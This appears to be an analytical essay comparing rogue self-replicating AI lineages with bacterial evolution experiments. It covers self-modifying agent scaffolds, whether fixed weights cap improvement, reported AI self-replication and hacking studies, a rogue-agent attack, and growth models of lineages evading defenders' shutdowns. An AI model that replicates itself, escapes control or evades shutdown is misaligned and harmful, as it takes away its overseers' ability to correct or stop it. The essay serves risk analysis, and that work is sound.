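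The exponent can also change if improvements feed back into the search. A better AI model can do better research on the next one, whereas fitter bacteria don't produce better-chosen mutations. Suppose R grows in proportion to A^c. The proportional growth rate of A then depends on A^(c − β), so it falls as A rises only if c is less than β. With β at 2, a tenfold increase in time eventually multiplies A by about 3.2 if c is 0, and by 10 if c is 1. If c is 2, growth is exponential, and if c is above 2, growth is even faster until a limit outside the equation stops it.

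METR's findings suggest that c is above zero at Anthropic, since most of the acceleration probably came from AI. They don't show that c exceeds β, because Anthropic's computing power is also growing, and about a year of faster progress is too short to tell how the curve will continue. If the language model stays the same while the programs it writes improve, systems like CodeEvolve lack this feedback, so their c is close to zero, apart from whatever the model gains by seeing better examples.

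Many problems limit how far a solution can improve, although the equation includes no such limit. No proposer can raise a yield above 100% or fit larger circles into a square than geometry allows. Once a search reaches the limit, it needs a different problem to make further gains, much as bacteria that had adapted to scarce glucose could still improve when nitrogen was limited. People have done much of the work of defining problems for AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

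## Self-modifying agents with fixed weights: how far software changes go

CodeEvolve and similar systems improve programs that people give them, while the language model that proposes the changes stays the same. An AI agent's scaffold is also a program, so an agent that can write code can try to improve itself. It usually can't retrain its model, because the developer keeps the weights private or training needs too much hardware. A rogue AI lineage in this position could change its prompts, tools, memory and code, but its weights would seem to cap what it could do, and its improvement would have to level off.

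### What a scaffold can change

Some researchers call the scaffold a harness. Each part of it affects the agent in a different way.

| Part | What a rewrite can change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which of its abilities the model uses, and in what order | The abilities themselves |
| Tools | What the agent can look up, calculate, edit and test | How well the model chooses tools and interprets results |
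| Memory | Which earlier findings the model sees | How much it can read at once and what it makes of it |
| Control code | The number of attempts, the checks and the division of work | Mistakes that every copy of the model makes |

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, express the argument for a cap as an inequality. Suppose an agent keeps revising its work, and each round raises the quality by some amount η. Suppose also that the weights W allow a maximum quality of V\*(W), whatever scaffold the model builds. The gains can then never add up to more than the distance from the starting quality V₀ to that maximum:

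η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ V\*(W) − V₀

If the agent starts at 0.20 and the maximum is 0.80, its future gains can total at most 0.60. The gain per round must then shrink towards zero if the rounds continue indefinitely.

The inequality assumes that the weights set a maximum, but nobody has measured it, and it could be very high. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, note that agents write their code in a language that can express any computation, so an agent could in principle rewrite the scripts that train a new model. The maximum also limits only the end point. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that a better scaffold could keep making new improvements possible for some time while the weights stay the same, so an auditor who checks only the weights could miss a period of rapid progress.

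### Agents that edit themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. The Darwin version tests each change instead. It began with one coding agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A model reads the logs of the parent's attempts and proposes one improvement, which the parent then makes in a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code. About half of the copies met this condition.

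After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ordinary software engineering; for example, the agents began to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, to retry when an attempt had changed only test files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

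Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the process removed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a smaller sample of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

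On SWE-bench, 19 of the 30 points could be gained with the unchanged starting agent writing all the modifications. Letting improved agents write them added another 11 points, which suggests a feedback that CodeEvolve lacks, in which better programs are also better at making improvements. But spending was not equal, since the full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the two main controls, the fixed modifier and the version without an archive, cost about $10,000 each. The team reports repeated runs only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

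Keeping lower-scoring agents in the archive also mattered. Along the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, scores twice fell below the parent's before rising again, much as the line that led to EQU in Avida passed through less fit programs. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, so their system chooses parents by the success of all their descendants.

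It improved from 40.0% to 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks after 800 task attempts, using less than half as much processor time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which reached 53.3%. The difference in score is only two tasks. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, with a better starting agent, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4% after 8,000 attempts. The longer run gained about half as many percentage points with ten times as many attempts, though the two runs also used different tasks.

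These experiments are too short to show how performance would change over the long term, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether the agents would keep improving in a longer run. They observed that gains tapered off quickly when the starting agent wrote every modification. The experiments also did not all use a single fixed model. In the 60-task comparison, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and the smaller GPT-5-mini solved the tasks, so GPT-5-mini had help that an isolated lineage might not have.

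### Better scaffolds leave less to gain

A test closer to the transplant experiments in bacteria is to give the same AI models scaffolds of different quality to improve. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) did this in *HarnessOpt-Bench* with five models on two benchmarks, GAIA for general assistants and Terminal-Bench for command-line work. They measured each gain as a share of the distance between the starting score and 100%, which accounts for better scaffolds having less room to improve.

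| Benchmark | Starting score | Average share of the remaining distance gained |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0% | 31.0% |
| GAIA | 47.5% | 16.3% |
| GAIA | 59.6% | 2.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 0% | 30.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | 24.1% | 13.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | 38.0% | 1.9% |

The scaffolds that scored zero did not work, so any working replacement counted as progress. But the gains also shrank sharply between the two working scaffolds on each benchmark.

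Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, give a simple reason why this can happen. If an agent solves a share p of its tasks, a change to its scaffold can fix some of the failures and break some of the successes. With r as the share of failures it fixes and q as the share of successes it breaks, the net gain is

(1 − p)r − pq

The method raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, from 73.2% to 76.4%. It fixed about 49% of the failures (r) and broke about 13% of the successes (q). With the same r and q, an agent that started at 20% would gain about 36 points, and one that started at 90% would lose about 7. In practice r and q would change with the agent. Still, the example shows that returns can diminish even when the weights have not reached any limit, because an agent that already works well has more that a change can break. The same is often true of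 fitter yeast strains.

A plateau may also mean that the search has stalled. On Terminal-Bench, the most successful combination of model and coding tool in Ursekar and colleagues' main experiment raised the score from 24% to about 45% on average. The same underlying model scored 61% in OpenCode, an existing scaffold used without changes, so with the same weights it could score well above what the automated search had reached. Newer models were generally better at improving scaffolds, across five releases in each of two model families over eight months. A lineage with fixed weights would not get this benefit, because the same model would have to keep finding its own improvements.

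Agents that revise a single piece of work show a similar slowdown. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave agents four rounds to fix each of 55 bugs. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, on a scale where 1 means that every test passes. Part of the fall is an artefact, because solved tasks add zeros to the average and the unsolved ones are harder. In a separate study of software projects, less code was changed as AI-assisted work sessions went on, but the decline was similar for human programmers before AI tools existed. These data show a slowdown, but they can't show that fixed weights cause it.

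### Gains that don't carry over

A scaffold can also improve on one benchmark by adapting to its peculiarities. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models each study its own failures and edit its own scaffold. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. GLM-5 improved the most, from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, which tests work across several applications. Scores also rose on tasks whose logs the models never saw, but the system used the results on those tasks to decide which edits to keep, so they were not a fully independent test.

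Xia and colleagues tried the same method on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a stricter test, developing the scaffold on one set of tasks and evaluating it on a different benchmark. The score rose only from 73.2% to 73.5%. Another method, Meta-Harness, improved results on the development tasks but lowered the score on the new benchmark to 69.0%. Their own method's gain of 3.2 points carried over to the new benchmark when they used 100 development tasks, but with 25 or 50 the method made the agent worse there.

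Self-modification can improve an agent, but score gains on familiar tasks tend to exaggerate the improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent gained 8.2 points on the benchmark used in its search and 5.3 on unseen tasks from a related one. The LTEE's bacteria similarly adapted to their flasks, and some lost the ability to grow on other foods.

### Better scaffold or better model?

If weights set a cap, replacing the model should bring gains that scaffold changes can't. The Polyglot results support this. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold raised the score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly above what o3-mini reached after 80 iterations of scaffold rewriting. The rewritten scaffold added only 1.3 points for Claude.

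On SWE-bench, the result was almost the reverse. In the starting scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20.0% and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0%. In the rewritten scaffold, the newer model scored 59.5%. A scaffold can evidently be so limiting that a better model makes no difference, and improvements developed with one model can help its successor even more. *HarnessCompass* (2026) notes that changing only the scaffold can bring gains comparable to a model upgrade.

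In the Self-Harness experiments, three models each improved their own scaffold. Afterwards, GLM-5 ranked first, MiniMax M2.5 second and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B third on all three benchmarks. On two of them, Qwen's final score was still below the other models' starting scores. On AppWorld it exceeded both, so software changes made up for the weaker model on one benchmark out of three.

Among stronger models, a new release can also raise scores more than a scaffold rewrite. Xia and colleagues list DeepSWE scores for ten models in the same simple scaffold, ranging from 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 74% for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5 scored 15 points higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8 (59%), while their scaffold changes added between 1.7 and 7.9 points for the models they tested. Those changes still put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ahead of GPT-6 Astra in the simple scaffold. Rewriting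 can close a small gap between models, but these results give no evidence that it could close a gap of 60 points.

### More computation and better notes

A lineage can also improve its results with the same weights by using more compute on each task. If there is a reliable test for correct answers, a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem can raise that chance to 88% by making 20 independent attempts. Some scaffold improvements work this way. In one run, Ursekar and colleagues recorded Claude Opus 5 increasing the number of parallel attempts from three to six. Higher-scoring agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine also tended to cost more to run.

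Extra attempts don't help with a problem the model has no chance of solving. They also help less when copies make the same mistakes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 agents, all using models from one family, and found that none of the agents could solve some of the tasks. On 23 of the 55 tasks, more than half the agents failed, so a majority vote would have been wrong. Choosing the best of several answers can reach the best agent's limit sooner but can't exceed it.

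Memory is different because it can contain information that the weights lack. *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a system that keeps its agents simple and stores what they learn in a shared knowledge base. Later agents use notes about missing files and failed approaches instead of rediscovering the same problems. An agent can also build up tools. Live-SWE-agent extends its own tools while it works on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

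Accumulated notes can also be wrong. *VERSE* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model revised other agents' scaffolds and wrote lessons for itself. The model did not test the lessons, and no later round beat the starting scaffold. A growing memory is therefore poor evidence of growing ability unless something checks its contents.

### Changing the weights after all

The cap applies only as long as the lineage can't change its weights. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, could raise it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. These estimates are three years old, and they combine scaffold changes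 with fine-tuning, so they don't show what is possible with fixed weights. They also estimated that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training cost, which would be less than $100,000 for a model that cost $10 million to train.

The hardware needed depends mainly on the model's size. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they take up 70 gigabytes, which just fits on a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end home computer. Training every parameter by standard methods takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 560 gigabytes, which requires at least seven of the 80-gigabyte processors. Methods that train only a small add-on need far less. A model with a trillion parameters needs almost 30 times as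 much memory in each case.

*SIA* (2026) describes a newer system that updates its model's weights as well as its scaffold. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) reports that a coding model trained on tasks derived from its own earlier attempts gained 7.8 points on SWE-bench Verified in three rounds, reaching 50.4%. Retraining doesn't guarantee continued improvement, though. Two competing methods peaked in the second round and then got worse, and a third levelled off earlier than Socratic-SWE.

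A lineage could also replace its model with a newer one whose weights are public. It would not need to know how to train the new model, because the developer would already have trained it. It would need enough hardware to run the model, and its old scaffold might lose some of its advantages. Ursekar and colleagues tested improved scaffolds with other models, and on three of their four benchmarks, every scaffold kept only part of its gain. Even so, a much better model with a partly suitable scaffold could be a large improvement overall.

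### A soft cap that others can raise

None of these experiments shows an agent reaching the limit of its weights. Improvements stopped or shrank because the search stalled, because changes broke things that already worked, or because the scaffold had adapted to one set of tasks. More computation, better tools and reliable notes can all improve performance further, so the limit is not fixed in practice. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose measuring it by holding a model fixed, adding capabilities to its scaffold one at a time and recording which new tasks it can solve given many attempts, but they have not run that experiment.

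The cap still matters, because rewriting improved crude scaffolds a lot but good ones mostly by a few points. A lineage with only one fixed model would probably improve quickly at first and then much more slowly. If it could get better models, each new one could start another period of rapid improvement, and the timing would depend largely on when other people released them.

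## From bacteria to AI lineages: where the comparison holds

How well bacteria predict what a rogue AI lineage would do depends on whether the two share the features that cause the bacteria's behaviour. Bacteria and Avida's programs are made of entirely different things, yet in both, fitness rose past ceilings fitted to early data. What an organism is made of therefore probably matters less than how its variants arise, how many of them compete and how much the environment changes. An AI lineage could differ from bacteria in all of these, so each laboratory result needs a separate check before it is applied to AI.

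### Would selection shape AI populations?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems already meet the basic conditions for natural selection: they vary, some versions last and multiply better than others, and later versions resemble the ones they came from. Selfish species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones, so Hendrycks expects the most successful AI agents to pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

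In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders who refuse to breed from aggressive dogs get docile ones, so the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Companies still decide which AI models to build and release, and Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication. Engineers can also partly predict what a change will do, and they copy good ideas from rival products, so AI lineages don't branch as separately as species do. *The Resource Frame*, from AI Prospects, adds that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive.

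The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this is too reassuring. In a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they object that AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which affects how well humans can control the system, whereas farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect their control over the animal. Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes software has some of the skills it would need to escape human control.

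Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for millennia, and that deceiving people doesn't help a deployed model leave more descendants. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable thresholds because regulators can't otherwise tell when a system has moved from one scenario to the other.

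A rogue lineage would already be competing without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs that "go feral" in this way could be a grave danger, although they add that intelligent agents might plan their own changes, in which case their evolution would not be blind. The dispute is mostly about which traits would spread, and we can't tell from any of these arguments whether a lineage would keep improving or level off.

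### What researchers have observed

In 2024 the evaluation group METR analysed the threat of rogue AI agents replicating themselves. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of these agents, but it prioritised testing general autonomy over setting a separate threshold for replication. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, which separately tests the abilities an agent would need to replicate, such as obtaining its own weights and paying for computing power.

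*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates RepliBench (2025) as weak evidence against autonomous replication and a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence for it. Neither study showed an AI system replicating for a sustained period under realistic conditions without human help.

Newer models have come closer. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research reported that AI agents broke into computers and copied themselves there, though the researchers had planted flaws in the target machines (Euronews, 2026). In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests at Anthropic. They expect small models to match this by the end of 2026 and think a lineage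 of small models might double within days.

Outside such tests, rogue agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses that attack to distinguish breaking into and out of computer systems, which AI agents have done, from full escape, which remains hypothetical.

Nobody has observed a rogue AI lineage for long enough to plot a fitness trajectory. The closest available evidence is a sandboxed experiment with toy language models, far too small to hold a conversation. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) started with a model that copied itself badly and let a population of 100 evolve. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%, mainly because of two mutations. The share can't exceed 100%, so this curve had to flatten, and it doesn't show whether a capable lineage would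 level off.

### Fitness is not capability

In the LTEE, fitness is growth in a flask. For a rogue AI lineage, it would be the rate at which running copies start new ones, minus the rate at which defenders shut copies down. Suppose each copy starts an average of 0.20 new copies a day, and defenders shut down 10% of copies a day. The lineage then grows by 10% a day. Suppose also that a more capable version needs larger, scarcer computers, so each copy starts only 0.12 new ones a day. At the same shutdown rate, that version grows by 2% a day. If the two versions begin in equal numbers, the less capable one outnumbers the other almost 200 to 1 after ten weeks.

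Hintze's toy models show the same separation. One lineage, selected for accurate, efficient copying, cut the computation needed for a copy more than 20,000-fold and lost part of its network. Another could answer 100 factual questions at the start but only 84 after 300 steps; answering them did not affect its fitness. The LTEE's hypermutators likewise lost abilities that gave them no advantage in the flask.

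That result probably applies to AI lineages too, which makes a lineage's spread weaker evidence of its capability. A rogue lineage could become more common while getting worse at most tasks. It could also become more capable without spreading faster if something else, such as the supply of suitable computers, limited its growth.

### Exact copying

Software can avoid the copying errors that are inevitable in bacteria. A program can check a copy by comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, with that of the original. If the two match, the files are almost certainly identical. The rate of new harmful mutations, U, is then zero, and in the formula for Muller's ratchet the best class has N·e⁰ = N members, the entire population. The ratchet can't turn even in a lineage of ten copies, so model weights would not lose fitness as bottlenecked viruses and yeast do.

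Notes and code that agents rewrite could still accumulate mistakes, but a lineage that stored earlier versions could go back to them, much as the LTEE's researchers restart a contaminated population from frozen samples. Decline would be more likely if a model had to teach its successor instead of copying its weights. Hintze tried this with a small pre-trained model. After training on two billion tokens (pieces of text), the successor recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on benchmarks, and Hintze expects each further generation to lose more.

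Exact copying also removes the variation that selection needs. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so they are at most a marginal case of natural selection. Random changes to the weights are a poor source of variation. Hintze let 400 populations of toy models inherit randomly mutated weights for up to 5,000 generations. Average accuracy on a simple task rose from 50% to between 57% and 60% and then stalled, although a perfect solution existed. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, and 12 stopped changing because they evolved a way to switch mutation off. Hintze also ran 80 further populations in which unchanged copies had a fitness of zero, and all 80 died out.

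Selection had also lowered the mutation rate in the LTEE population Ara−1, but a bacterium can't reduce it to zero. An AI lineage that copies itself exactly would tend neither to decay nor to improve unless something changes it on purpose. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expects evolvable AI to change itself this way, by inheriting acquired traits and improving by design instead of waiting for random mutations. The experiments on directed search are a better guide to such a lineage than the LTEE, where improvement depends on the supply of mutations. Its weights would still loosely limit how far it could improve.

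### A few copies instead of millions

Each day in an LTEE flask starts with about 5 million cells. A rogue AI lineage might have only hundreds of copies, since each needs a computer that can run the model. In a population that small, chance can outweigh small benefits.

Suppose a lineage keeps 50 copies of an old version and 50 of a new one running, replacing any it loses. Defenders shut down 10% of the old copies a day and 9% of the new ones. On average, the new version loses half a copy less per day, but chance typically shifts the daily difference by about three copies. It would take about four and a half months to distinguish the advantage from chance by the usual standard of two standard deviations. With 5,000 copies of each version, it would take less than two days.

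Much of the LTEE's later improvement seems to have come from mutations with very small benefits. A small AI lineage could not select such changes by waiting to see which copies survive. Its fitness would more likely rise in large steps separated by long pauses, as in Avida. Agents could instead test small changes on benchmarks, but that would measure capability rather than survival.

One copy of an AI can send a useful change to all the others, so clonal interference would slow an AI lineage much less than it slows bacteria, although copies of the same model would often find the same improvements and so have less to share.

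Smaller lineages are also more likely to die out. With the earlier rates of 0.20 new copies and 0.10 shutdowns a day, a lineage that starts from one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for one that starts from ten. These figures assume that each copy is shut down independently, but identical copies share the same weaknesses, so a single countermeasure might remove most of them at once.

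### Defenders and markets

The LTEE's medium has hardly changed since 1988, but a rogue AI lineage would face people trying to stop it. In the closest laboratory parallel, coevolution with phages sped up genetic change but left bacteria growing no better than their ancestor. Efforts to stop an AI lineage might likewise keep it changing while improving only its ability to avoid shutdown.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn, in a passage Boudry quotes, that imperfect containment selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Such selection requires inherited differences. If every copy is identical, those that survive a partial shutdown do so by luck, and their copies will be no harder to stop. The warning applies once the copies differ, or once survivors learn from the shutdown and pass on what they learned.

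Boudry expects an arms race without a permanent winner. He points out that computer viruses and their defenders have kept adapting for decades without a catastrophe, and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But people write most new malware, so the record mainly shows that defenders can keep up with human attackers. When bacteria and phages evolve together in laboratory flasks, one side often wins, usually the bacteria.

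Markets would change the environment too. Cheaper hardware or a better public model could make new gains possible, much as a change of medium did for the LTEE's bacteria. Defenders could use the same hardware and models. If they raised the daily shutdown rate in the earlier example from 10% to 25%, the lineage would shrink by 5% a day, even though no copy had become worse. Its W could still be rising if its current version was shrinking more slowly than the original would have. These changes could help or hurt the lineage, and they make an early fitness curve a less reliable basis for forecasts than in the LTEE.

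### Two lineages with the same early gains

Generations, the unit used for bacteria, are a poor measure of time for AI lineages. A lineage that doubled every three days would need about 410 years to reach 50,000 generations, but an agent can rewrite its scaffold many times between copies. The example below therefore counts days.

Suppose two AI lineages evolve to spread faster, and let W be each lineage's rate of spread after t days, relative to that of its original version under the same conditions. One follows a hyperbola, W = 1 + 0.75t / (t + 45), with a ceiling of 1.75. The other follows a power law, W = (0.168t + 1)^0.146, with no ceiling. The numbers are invented, chosen so that the curves match at 30 and 90 days.

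| Time | W, hyperbola | W, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| 30 days | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 60 days | 1.43 | 1.42 |
| 90 days | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 180 days | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| 1 year | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| 10 years | 1.74 | 2.55 |

The curves are never more than 0.02 apart in the first 90 days. That gap is smaller than the 3% error of a typical LTEE measurement, and defenders would have the added difficulty of counting copies that may be hiding from them. Even at 180 days, the lineages differ by only about 3%. Defenders who acted within the first few months would face nearly the same problem in both cases, and could not tell from the early data which lineage had a ceiling. The ceiling would make a large difference only if the lineage survived for years.
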